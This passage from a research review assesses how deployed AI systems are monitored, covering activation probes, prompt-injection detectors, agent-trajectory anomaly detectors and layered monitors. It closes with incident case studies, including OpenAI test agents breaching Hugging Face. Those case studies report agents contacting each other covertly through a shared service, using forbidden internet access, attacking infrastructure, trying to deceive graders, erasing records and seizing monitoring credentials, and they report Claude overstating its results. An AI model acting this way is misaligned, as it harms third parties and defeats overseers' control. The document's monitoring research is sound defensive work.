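The final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored live production traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this rate with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the improvement seems to have come from something other than the new architecture.

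On a service with a million requests a day, the probe would pass about 55,000 to the larger classifier, and the system would refuse about 500. One cannot tell from the refusal rate alone how many of the 500 are attacks. If ten are, precision is 2 per cent, in line with the base-rate calculation. The other 490 refusals would annoy customers but take up no analyst's time, because they are automatic. The escalation and refusal rates are still impressively low for live traffic, but they come from the company that developed the system, and they apply to a narrow subject that few honest customers ask about.

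### Probes on a model's activations

A small classifier that reads a language model's activations adds almost no computation, because the model already produces those activations as it runs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

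Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise prompts that ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was long prompts. A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose a prompt contains 100,000 tokens of ordinary computer code and a harmful request of 20 tokens, and the probe gives each harmful token a score of 5 and every other token −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful request. If the probe instead averages each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, the score is 5.

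The researchers' preferred probe works roughly this way, giving extra weight to the tokens that matter most. They compared it with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they prompted to judge each request.

| Test | Averaging probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
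| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Keeping the highest score can cause false alarms on long prompts, because a prompt of a million tokens contains many harmless passages that might score highly. One probe that kept only the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82 per cent of the long harmless prompts. Training an older design directly on long prompts worked about as well as the researchers' own method but cost 22 times as much.

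Combining the probe with the judge gave the best results, with fewer errors than either made alone, although the margins of error were wide. The system accepted the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining prompts, about 8 per cent, to the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. The percentages come from test sets, and the team chose thresholds that treat a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Even so, a false-positive rate of 0.7 per cent on a million harmless requests a day would mean 7,000 false flags daily. That would be tolerable if each flag only sent the request to a second check.

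Probes are also the clearest example of the internal-state monitoring covered by provision 12.3 of the UK Code. A customer who rents a model would have to ask for this monitoring in the contract.

### Prompt-injection detectors on unfamiliar text

An agent that reads email and web pages needs a detector to check the text its tools return for attacks. Developers have released many small classifiers for this purpose, often with high published scores. *PromptShield* (2025) argued that, despite these scores, the detectors perform poorly at the low false-positive rates a live service needs. On its benchmark, the popular detector PromptGuard caught 22.8 per cent of attacks while flagging about 3 per cent of harmless inputs. The paper doubted that any provider would accept blocking so much harmless use.

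The most useful independent comparison is Liu's *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a single-author preprint with public code. Liu replayed the tool calls that solve each task in AgentDojo and τ-bench, two benchmarks that simulate agents at work. Every result was certain to be harmless because nobody had planted anything. Liu then placed attack text where an outsider could have written it, such as in a calendar entry or a product name, and replayed the same calls. Any result that differed from the clean version contained the attack.

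Liu ran fifteen detectors on these results and on BIPIA, an older collection of attacks inserted into emails, tables and answers to programming questions. The first column of figures gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks in which a detector at its default setting raised at least one false alarm. The other columns give the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Detector | Harmless tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks | τ-bench attacks | BIPIA attacks |
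|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

The fifteen detectors' rankings on BIPIA were unrelated to their rankings on AgentDojo. PIGuard had the best BIPIA score but caught one in fifty AgentDojo attacks. It also gave its highest possible score to a banking tool's message that a password had been updated.

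Liu traced much of this to training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included most of the attack sentences in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard caught those no more often than sentences missing from its training data (52.1 against 55.8 per cent). Horizon-Labs's training data contained none of the attacks Liu searched for, but it did include tool results with planted instructions. Detectors evidently learn to recognise a hostile input as a whole, including its format, so an unfamiliar format can defeat them even when the attack itself was in their training data.

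False-positive rates carried over between the two agent benchmarks much better than detection rates did. Operators can also measure them easily by replaying harmless tool results from their own logs. The rate per task matters more than the rate per item. If the rate is 1 per cent per tool result and errors are independent, an agent that reads 20 results has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Small changes in settings can also have a large effect. When Liu identified the input to Sheltron as a tool result instead of "other", the detector's false-positive rate on τ-bench fell from 85.6 to 4.4 per cent.

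Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. One detector achieved an F1 score above 0.98 on familiar data (F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate into one score with a maximum of 1), but it still flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections. None of the detectors they trained could, at any threshold, achieve an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10 per cent of these prompts. Extra training on harmless look-alikes nearly eliminated false positives on prompts written in the same style as the extra examples, but not on the public ones. The researchers chose the prompts to provoke mistakes, so a third is not an estimate of the false-positive rate in everyday traffic, though it may be closer to the rate at a software company whose customers constantly discuss security.

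Training on more varied collections doesn't remove the problem. Liu's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which used 18 datasets, found that classifiers did worse on a whole dataset held back from training than on test examples from the same sources as their training data.

Larger and newer models do not avoid the trade-off either. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tests detection on web pages, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-positive rate of the frontier models, 3.8 to 4.8 per cent, with an F1 score of 0.84 to 0.87. A specialised detector with only 0.8 billion parameters outperformed every general model, with an F1 score of 0.98 on pages in their original HTML and about 0.93 in two simplified formats. But this detector shares the benchmark's name and was probably trained on similar pages, so Liu's warning applies to it as well.

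Adaptive attackers defeat many published prompt detectors, and Liu treats the detection rates in the table as upper limits for that reason.

### Anomalies in an agent's actions

An agent's actions leave a sequence of records, much like the system calls that Hofmeyr and colleagues profiled in 1998. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) divides detection on these records into two approaches. The first uses explicit signals, such as the order of tool calls or an unexpected error. The second gives a language model the fuller record and asks it whether the behaviour fits the task, because some actions are anomalous only given what the user wanted.

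Either way, somebody has to define normal behaviour. Researchers have mostly done so by building datasets of good and bad sessions:

| Dataset | Normal sessions | Anomalous sessions | What makes a session anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajBench | 31,742 | 31,742 | Errors that researchers planted in expert solutions |
| RAS-Eval | 605 | 3,797 | Tampering with what tools receive or return |
| ATBench | 502 | 497 | Unsafe behaviour, including injections and malicious tools |

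Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, built TrajBench from expert solutions to tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical environments. They used a model to check that each solution was logically sound and treated those that passed as normal. They then altered one step and had a language model continue from the error. As a detector, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the resulting pairs of normal and altered solutions. Training raised its F1 score from 0.70 to 0.82, and the share of cases in which it identified both the faulty step and the nature of the fault from under 6 per cent to 54 per cent.

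This definition of normal includes efficiency, so a session is anomalous if fewer steps would have achieved the same result. An agent that checked an account balance twice before a large payment would count as anomalous, though many companies would want the second check. A security team using such a detector would receive alerts about wasted steps mixed with alerts about attacks.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared attack detectors that used only metadata (which tools the agent called, the length of each response and a code derived from the arguments) with detectors that used the text of the arguments and responses. On RAS-Eval tasks that were absent from training, one detector had an AUC of 0.64 with metadata and 0.92 with text. The attacks changed what the agent sent and received but mostly left the pattern of calls unchanged.

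Given that finding, a detector that had only a list of tool names and times would do little better than chance, even though such a list would arguably satisfy the UK Code's logging requirement. Logging text as well brings back the privacy problem, because the arguments of an email tool contain people's emails.

Zavrak's best detector on these tasks, which used decision trees, caught 92.7 per cent of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1 per cent of normal ones. At 10,000 normal sessions a day, it would raise about 700 false alerts. The result may be too favourable, because all the attacked sessions came from a single language model while the normal ones came from eight, so the detector could have partly learned that model's style. On ATBench, where sessions are shorter and the attacks subtler, the same method caught 64 per cent of attacked sessions and flagged 27 per cent of normal ones.

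The evidence is weakest on how these detectors treat benign but unusual tasks, because none of these studies measures this directly. The closest test is Zavrak's comparison of familiar and unfamiliar tasks. With metadata alone, the AUC was 0.90 when training and test sessions shared the same tasks, but 0.64 when they did not. The detector had apparently learned which tools belonged to which task, so it performed poorly on new tasks. Zavrak also cites an earlier detector that flagged 66.7 per cent of harmless data.

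TrajAD transferred better. Its F1 score on simulated physical tasks was 0.83 when Liu and colleagues left those tasks out of the training data, almost the same as when they included them. However, they had planted the anomalies in those tasks by the same procedure as in the training tasks, and the normal sessions were still expert solutions. A session in which an agent clumsily carries out an honest employee's odd request resembles neither the planted anomalies nor the expert solutions.

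Behaviour alone cannot always distinguish an agent from an ordinary program. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of finding agents that staff run without permission, paired an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections. A rule that considered only behaviour had to flag both or neither. The paper's detector told them apart by identifying the remote service each connected to, which for the agent was a language model.

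A compromised agent's action can also look the same as a legitimate one. If the manager asks the email assistant to send the last ten invoices to the company's outside accountant, the tool call looks just like the one that the hidden instruction caused. Only the source of the request differs, so the monitor needs the manager's request and the retrieved email as well as the action. MITRE's telemetry entry covers most of this material, but the operator has to store it in a form that links each action to the text that preceded it.

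Timing limits what a session monitor can prevent. Zavrak's detector works only after a session has ended, which suits an audit but is too late to stop the invoices from being sent out. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) presents a small model that takes 32 milliseconds per check, compared with 556 to 734 for language models acting as judges. Over 20 tool calls, its checks take less than a second in total, while the judges take more than ten. Its F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 come from synthetic sessions, and the judges scored as high as 0.95.

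### Layers and shared blind spots

Since a monitor at any position misses some attacks, the usual advice is to use several. Suppose a monitor on retrieved text and another on tool calls each miss 10 per cent of attacks. Together they miss only 1 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 10 per cent if they miss the same attacks.

The way the operator combines two monitors' alerts also affects the error rates. If either monitor can block an action, their false alarms add up. Assuming independent errors, two monitors with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent each would together produce a rate of nearly 2 per cent. If both must agree, as when a monitor that uses little compute selects what a more compute-intensive one will check, false alarms become rarer but misses add up. Two monitors that each catch 90 per cent would then catch 81 per cent, again assuming independent errors. Anthropic's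 final system is close to the second arrangement, since the probe passes on far more exchanges than the system refuses, and a weighted average of the two monitors' scores then decides. In Google's combination, the probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, so the monitors need not agree.

Some evidence suggests that detectors make different enough errors for layering them to help. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, a probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although the researchers tuned the combinations on the test data. The mistakes may differ because a probe uses the protected model's internal values, while a separate classifier processes the text from scratch.

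A second check can help even if the same model performs it. *BrowseSafe++* examined cases in which a model followed an injected instruction while carrying out a task. In 74 per cent of them, the same model flagged the page as an attack when its only job was to look for one. Models therefore fail to use their ability to detect some attacks during a task, and a separate detection step could catch some of the attacks they miss.

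Other results support the objection that monitors share blind spots. *WAInjectBench* (2025) combined several text detectors for web agents. The combination did much better than the best single detector on hostile emails, messages and pop-up text, but only slightly better on several other attacks, where the detectors caught largely the same examples. Liu found that almost every detector missed most injections that ask for a harmless but unrelated task. PIGuard, which was trained on similar data, caught 93 per cent of them. The next best detector caught 39 per cent, and no other method caught more than 20. Even if their errors were fully independent, two detectors with rates of 39 and 20 per cent would together catch only about half.

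Monitors in different positions should be less likely to miss the same attacks than several classifiers reading the same text, because they work from different information. But these experiments mostly combined detectors in one position, so the size of that advantage is uncertain. An operator can measure it by sending 200 planted attacks through the whole system and recording which monitors miss each one. If two monitors each miss 20 attacks and their misses are independent, about two attacks should get past both. If 15 do, the second monitor has caught only five of the 20 that the first one missed.

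## What deployed systems and incident reports show

The public record of attacks on real systems covers only attacks that someone noticed and reported, so it cannot be used to calculate detection rates. It does give some evidence of which signals led to detection, who noticed first and how long that took. Customers were using some of the models involved, while others were being tested inside the company that built them, often with some safeguards switched off.

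### A working phishing detector

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined phishing pages that had evaded a security company's deployed machine-learning detector. The attackers had made simple changes to their pages, and the researchers found no sign of the mathematical optimisation that most attacks in research papers rely on.

This matters when an operator chooses what to monitor. An attacker who alters a page once and publishes it leaves no run of near-identical queries, so a stateful detector has nothing to compare. Tests against optimised attacks may also be a poor guide to how a detector handles the most common attacks. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it predates language-model agents, which could do more elaborate work for an attacker at little cost.

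Defenders later learn about some of the phishing pages their detector missed, because some victims complain. They are less likely to learn about missed misuse of a language model this way, because there is often no victim who can tell that a model was involved.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its deployed coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

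The attackers' software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, and Anthropic reports that each task looked legitimate in isolation. The activity was eventually detected because it was sustained. A monitor that judged one prompt at a time would have had little to flag, so the case supports judging whole sessions or accounts.

Anthropic also found evidence in the traffic. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than a person could work. Far more data went into the model than text came out, which suggested that Claude was sorting through stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader. Both signs come from counts and times alone. Metadata was nearly useless in Zavrak's tests on unfamiliar tasks, but the attacks in those tests barely changed the pattern of calls. Neither sign would be enough by itself, since any honest company that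 runs Claude from its own software also sends requests at machine speed.

Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and working with the authorities. It does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took. It acknowledges that the group launched its attacks before it was noticed.

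The model's own output was an unreliable record of the damage. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and occasionally made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. An investigator who read only Claude's summaries would overestimate what the group had stolen. The results returned by each tool are better evidence, and the victims' own logs are better still. Anthropic had Claude's output and the tool results but not the victims' logs, because it sees only how people use Claude.

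### Extraction across 24,000 accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on answers collected from its deployed model, Claude. Developers call this method distillation and use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which violated Claude's terms of use.

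That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. If each account had been active for three months, it would have sent about seven requests a day, fewer than many honest customers send. A detector like PRADA, which examines one account at a time, would have had very little evidence from an average account.

VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges*, a secondary source, attributes the identification of the three companies to other links between the accounts, namely shared internet addresses, payment patterns and metadata that pointed to individual researchers. It attributes 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. If it is right about how the companies were identified, ordinary correlation of the kind covered by DE.AE-03 played a large part. That gives some support to NIST's view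 that standard practices are enough for correlating events, although these signals may have served only to identify the companies after something else had exposed the activity.

Behaviour across accounts also provided evidence of the attacks. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to the summary in xskill's repost of Anthropic's announcement, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Many honest customers try a new model on its first day, so the switch is more suspicious when thousands of accounts that share payment details make it together than when one account does.

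According to the same summary, Anthropic responded with new classifiers, "fingerprints" of suspicious behaviour, data sharing with other developers, stricter checks on new accounts, and countermeasures in the product and the model. The accusation rests on Anthropic's own records and concerns its competitors, so it deserves more caution than an independently confirmed report.

### The Hugging Face breach as the victim saw it

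In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share models and datasets. Both companies have published detailed accounts, so readers can compare what Hugging Face noticed with what OpenAI noticed.

The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday 11 July. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The last action in its reconstruction dates from Monday 13 July, so the company probably detected the intrusion around then, about two days after the breach began. It did not yet know whose agents they were.

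Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's anomaly-detection system with detecting an attack. The system uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in security telemetry. Correlation between several alerts, rather than any single alert, exposed the attack.

Later accounts are more critical. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises the timeline that Hugging Face released on 27 July. Several layers of monitoring had produced signals, but nobody gave them the higher priority they should have had, and nobody connected them while the attack was in progress. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that Hugging Face's defences blocked many attempts over several days without anyone responding. Kaspersky sells security products and so has an interest in such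 lessons, but the point is sound and applies equally to language-model monitors that block requests automatically.

These accounts are compatible if the correlation worked but came late. The weekend timing may have contributed to a delay. Among other improvements, Hugging Face announced that a severe signal now alerts a responder within minutes "any day of the week".

All of these signals came from monitoring servers, accounts and networks. Hugging Face could detect the break-in without access to the agents' prompts or reasoning during the attack, but it needed more information to understand what had happened. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had been using, then matched these with its own platform logs. This allowed it to reconstruct about 17,600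 actions between 9 and 13 July. Other victims may not be able to recover the attacker's logs.

Hugging Face first tried to investigate by analysing the logs with commercial models, but the providers' safety monitoring blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The monitoring could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Detectors make the same error in tests on harmless security questions, but here it had more serious consequences. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. It finished the analysis in hours and says this work would usually take days. It advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need it.

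### The same breach inside OpenAI

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI reduced its usual cyber safeguards for the test to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, in a test configuration that differed from the one customers use.

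OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows that staff had several chances to notice what was happening:

- **Around 26 May.** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software service, and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a search for services that a network's machines are running. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
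- **5 July.** The agents' heavy use of the service had caused an outage the night before. Responders investigating it discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control. They took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
- **19 July.** The monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests linked to the same service. This time the investigation led to the shutdown of the test.

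The agents had been back on the internet since 8 July, more than eleven days before the alert on 19 July. By then the attack on Hugging Face was over and the company had announced it.

Even the announcement of the breach did not reveal OpenAI's connection to it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again because its own investigation had found Hugging Face credentials that needed to be revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because its attacker had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that appeared in OpenAI's own inquiry. Each company had part of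 the evidence, and they could have compared it on 17 July if either had known what to ask.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The failure to act seems more instructive, because conventional monitoring of networks, availability and identities did detect the agents in June and July. An agent that attacks computers leaves many of the same traces as a human intruder. The July outage also illustrates why NIST's overlay outline links performance to security, since staff uncovered a compromise while restoring a failed service.

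The decision of 27 June was harder than it looks in hindsight, because staff were running a test in which agents were supposed to attack software, and a port sweep may well have looked like part of the exercise. Anomaly detection works poorly when a system's normal activity is hacking. This behaviour differed from the expected attacks because it targeted OpenAI's own infrastructure and involved messages between agents that should have been working separately. A monitor would need to be given the limits of each test to detect either difference.

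OpenAI also had no settled category for what its staff had found. It concedes that such behaviour does not always fit traditional safety or security incidents, and that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board. The Profile's entry for declaring incidents (DE.AE-08) does not address this problem, because it leaves existing criteria unchanged. The June activity would probably have qualified as an "SI control incident" under the definition that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October, since agents had taken significant actions that nobody instructed and had undermined their operator's controls.

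### Monitoring that developers added

Before the breach, OpenAI mostly used its chain-of-thought monitors on internal coding agents, not on research tests. These monitors examine the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI has since extended them to training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to cover all work in which a model has access to tools.

The monitors now look at reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity together. Sequences matter because a step that can be harmless on its own, such as writing a file to a shared service, may cause harm if another agent then reads the file and acts on it. OpenAI lists deception, cheating, removal of data, sabotage and attempts to get around security among the behaviors it wants to detect.

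OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the people paged can't prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue a run, whereas on 27 June it was in effect on those who wanted to stop it.

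Other additions, closer to general security practice, include shared monitoring of identities and networks across research systems, more sensors on individual machines, decoys that only an intruder would touch, and automated probes that test whether the controls still work. The probes match the planted test attacks that an organisation could use under CA-7.

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It also reports that auto-review, a production safeguard in which a second model checks risky tool calls, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session it tested. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them after studying the incident, and it admits that hindsight helped it recognise this kind of behaviour. It does not say how often the same monitors flag harmless sessions. A page would have helped only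 if the responders had acted on it, and those on call in June had an alert but did not stop the test.

The 30-minute rule depends heavily on that missing rate. Zavrak's best detector would raise about 700 false alerts a day on 10,000 normal sessions. If each took the full half-hour to dismiss, staff would spend 350 hours a day on them. OpenAI pages people only for the most serious alerts, which should greatly reduce the number. But people will push to relax a rule that stops work by default if most of the stops prove unnecessary.

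The monitors also depend on models continuing to write down what they are doing, as they did in this incident. OpenAI found that its models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the software that graded them. Some of the models tried to erase or alter records of their work, but OpenAI found no case in which this changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. OWASP's caution about stated reasoning still applies, because models may not be as explicit in future incidents.

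Monitoring tools can become targets too. On 19 July, about two and a half hours after the alert, agents gained access to a store of 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Logs are safer on a system that the monitored agents cannot reach, even with administrator rights elsewhere.

### How long detection took

The table separates the two sides of the Hugging Face breach, because each company detected it independently.

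| Case | AI system | First known signal and who noticed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | Detector in service | Researchers examined pages that had evaded it | Not measured |
| GTG-1002 | Claude Code, in service | Sustained activity, noticed by Anthropic | No start date given; ten days to investigate |
| Extraction from Claude | In service | Patterns linking accounts, noticed by Anthropic | More than 16 million exchanges before disclosure |
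| Hugging Face, as victim | Production systems in service, attacked by agents under test | Correlated security alerts, noticed by Hugging Face | About two days |
| Hugging Face, inside OpenAI | Models under test | Agents' messages and forbidden internet access, noticed by an internal team in May | Over six weeks from that sighting to the breach; nine more days to link the two |
| Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI agent | — | At least six weeks until OpenAI knew; twelve weeks until it told the government |
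| Anthropic's test incidents | Models under test | — | At least three months from the earliest incident to disclosure |

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent accessed the portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. Detection therefore took at least six weeks, and reporting took at least ten more days. Better monitoring would shorten the detection delay but not the reporting delay, which is a matter of procedure.

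Anthropic disclosed its own test incidents on 30 July, the earliest of which dated from April. In cases like these, an outside organisation may depend on the developer to tell it that an AI agent was responsible. The organisation's logs would show an address and some requests. Hugging Face had logs like this and could not identify the model from them.

A victim monitoring its own production systems had the shortest detection time in the table. The attack was very noisy and the company was technically skilled, so victims may not generally detect agents faster than developers do. The incident does suggest that test environments need the same monitoring as services in use, because OpenAI had concentrated its strongest safeguards on its customer products, and the agents that caused the damage were running outside those products.

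### Attacks missing from the record

Known cases are a biased sample, because an attack has to be detected before anyone can report it. Suppose attackers run 200 campaigns against language models, of which 20 are noisy and 180 are quiet. Developers detect 80 per cent of the noisy ones and 5 per cent of the quiet ones, and they report everything they detect. The public then learns of 16 noisy campaigns and nine quiet ones, and the other 175 go unreported. Noisy campaigns make up 64 per cent of the reported cases but only 10 per cent of the total.

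This objection applies to the signals in the table. Sustained activity exposed GTG-1002, and a flood of traffic brought down OpenAI's shared service. A patient attacker who sent a few requests a day might have set off neither alarm, and would not appear in the table. Average detection times have the same bias because they leave out attacks that are still undetected.

Growth in the number of reports is just as hard to interpret. The online malware catalogue Malpedia lists one group label for Anthropic's November 2025 report and 37 for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, both in its entry *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). There may have been more attackers by then, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding them or decided to report smaller cases.

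Developers also choose what to publish about themselves. OpenAI's report is unusually frank about missed warnings, but OpenAI selected the evidence. It commissioned an outside review from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that it asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The reviewers were therefore not asked to assess OpenAI's responses to those alerts, which are the decisions that matter most for judging its monitoring.

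Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, published a detailed timeline that provides a partial check on OpenAI's account because it draws partly on Hugging Face's own platform logs. The two accounts agree on the main dates, but the check is not fully independent because the timeline appeared on 27 July, six days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the breach. The reports on GTG-1002 and on extraction cannot be checked this way because no victim has published logs to compare with Anthropic's.

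An organisation can reduce the problem by searching old records again after each discovery. Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it reviewed millions of past sessions and found that an agent had first written a file to the shared service on 20 April, three months before OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have dated the start of the activity to late June.

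Two separate searches can also give a rough estimate of how many cases remain undetected. Suppose one team finds 20 suspicious sessions in a year of logs, a second team using a different method finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's cases. If it also found a quarter of all suspicious sessions, the total is about 60. The teams found 30 different sessions between them, so about 30 remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because two methods tend to find the same easy cases and miss the same difficult ones.

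## What practitioners say about their own monitoring

Incident reports come from the few organisations that detected an attack and chose to publish it. Surveys, interviews and workshops reach many others, including teams that have never found an attack on a model. These studies are good evidence of what teams record and find difficult, but much weaker evidence of whether their monitoring works.

### The NIST workshops

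*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent account. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three online workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 people. These figures add up to 216, but the paper also gives a total of more than 250.

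Many attendees did not run deployed systems. At the largest workshop, about 84 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, though attendees could choose more than one role. NIST made no recordings, so the quotations come from notes. Two reviewers sorted the remarks by theme, but Rao and colleagues do not state how many attendees held each view, and some findings may rest on a single comment. The workshops took place before the GTG-1002 attacks and the Hugging Face breach, which might have changed what attendees worried about.

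Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The model team's accuracy tracking falls under functionality, and tracking response times and outages falls under operations.

### A single barrier under security

Rao and colleagues define security monitoring as measuring where a system may be vulnerable to adversarial attacks and misuse. The only difficulty they list as specific to it is detecting deceptive behaviour by the AI system. A model that recognises monitoring might behave well while monitored and pursue other aims when detection is unlikely. One attendee asked whether a model might be trying to subvert the monitoring, and several papers in the review raise the same concern. NIST's *New Report*, a web page summarising the findings, describes methods for detecting deception as underexplored.

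If models do this, a log of good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, and so is a planted test the model recognises. The concern applies much more to language models and agents than to a fraud model that turns payment details into a score. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about trying to deceive their graders, so that case was easier to detect than the one the attendees feared.

The security list has no entry on evasion, extraction, poisoning or prompt injection, perhaps because attendees spent their time on other subjects rather than because they thought these problems were solved. Security made up a smaller share of the workshop remarks than of the literature. Rao and colleagues also put difficulties that affect several kinds of monitoring, such as reporting incidents and vulnerabilities, in a separate list.

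Some misuse falls under compliance instead. Attendees reported that many organisations do not check whether customers break their terms of service, for example by adapting a model to generate child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's extraction case also involved a breach of such terms. A company that divided the six kinds of monitoring among departments might send these cases to its lawyers, and its security analysts might never hear of them.

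### Standards, baselines and scattered logs

Workshop attendees wanted trusted standards for monitoring and did not know which commercial tools had been independently assessed. One remarked that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Part of this complaint is out of date, because several of the frameworks compared earlier appeared around or after the workshops. But those frameworks set no performance level for a detector, so a team still has little to help it judge whether its monitoring is good enough.

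Baselines are a problem even without an attacker. Attendees asked whether anyone had established a system's initial performance, and wanted thresholds for how far it could depart from that before someone had to act. They also lacked reliable correct answers to measure performance against. Drift tests pose a similar problem, because it is difficult to find a clean reference window.

Logs are often scattered among several systems. With the email assistant, one application might record the manager's request, while the model provider records the text the model processed and the mail server records the forwarded invoices. Unless the three records share an identifier, an analyst has to match them by time and guess which message led to which action. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem from earlier research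 on faults, in which staff respond to an alert by matching error flags by hand and contacting the teams that supplied the data.

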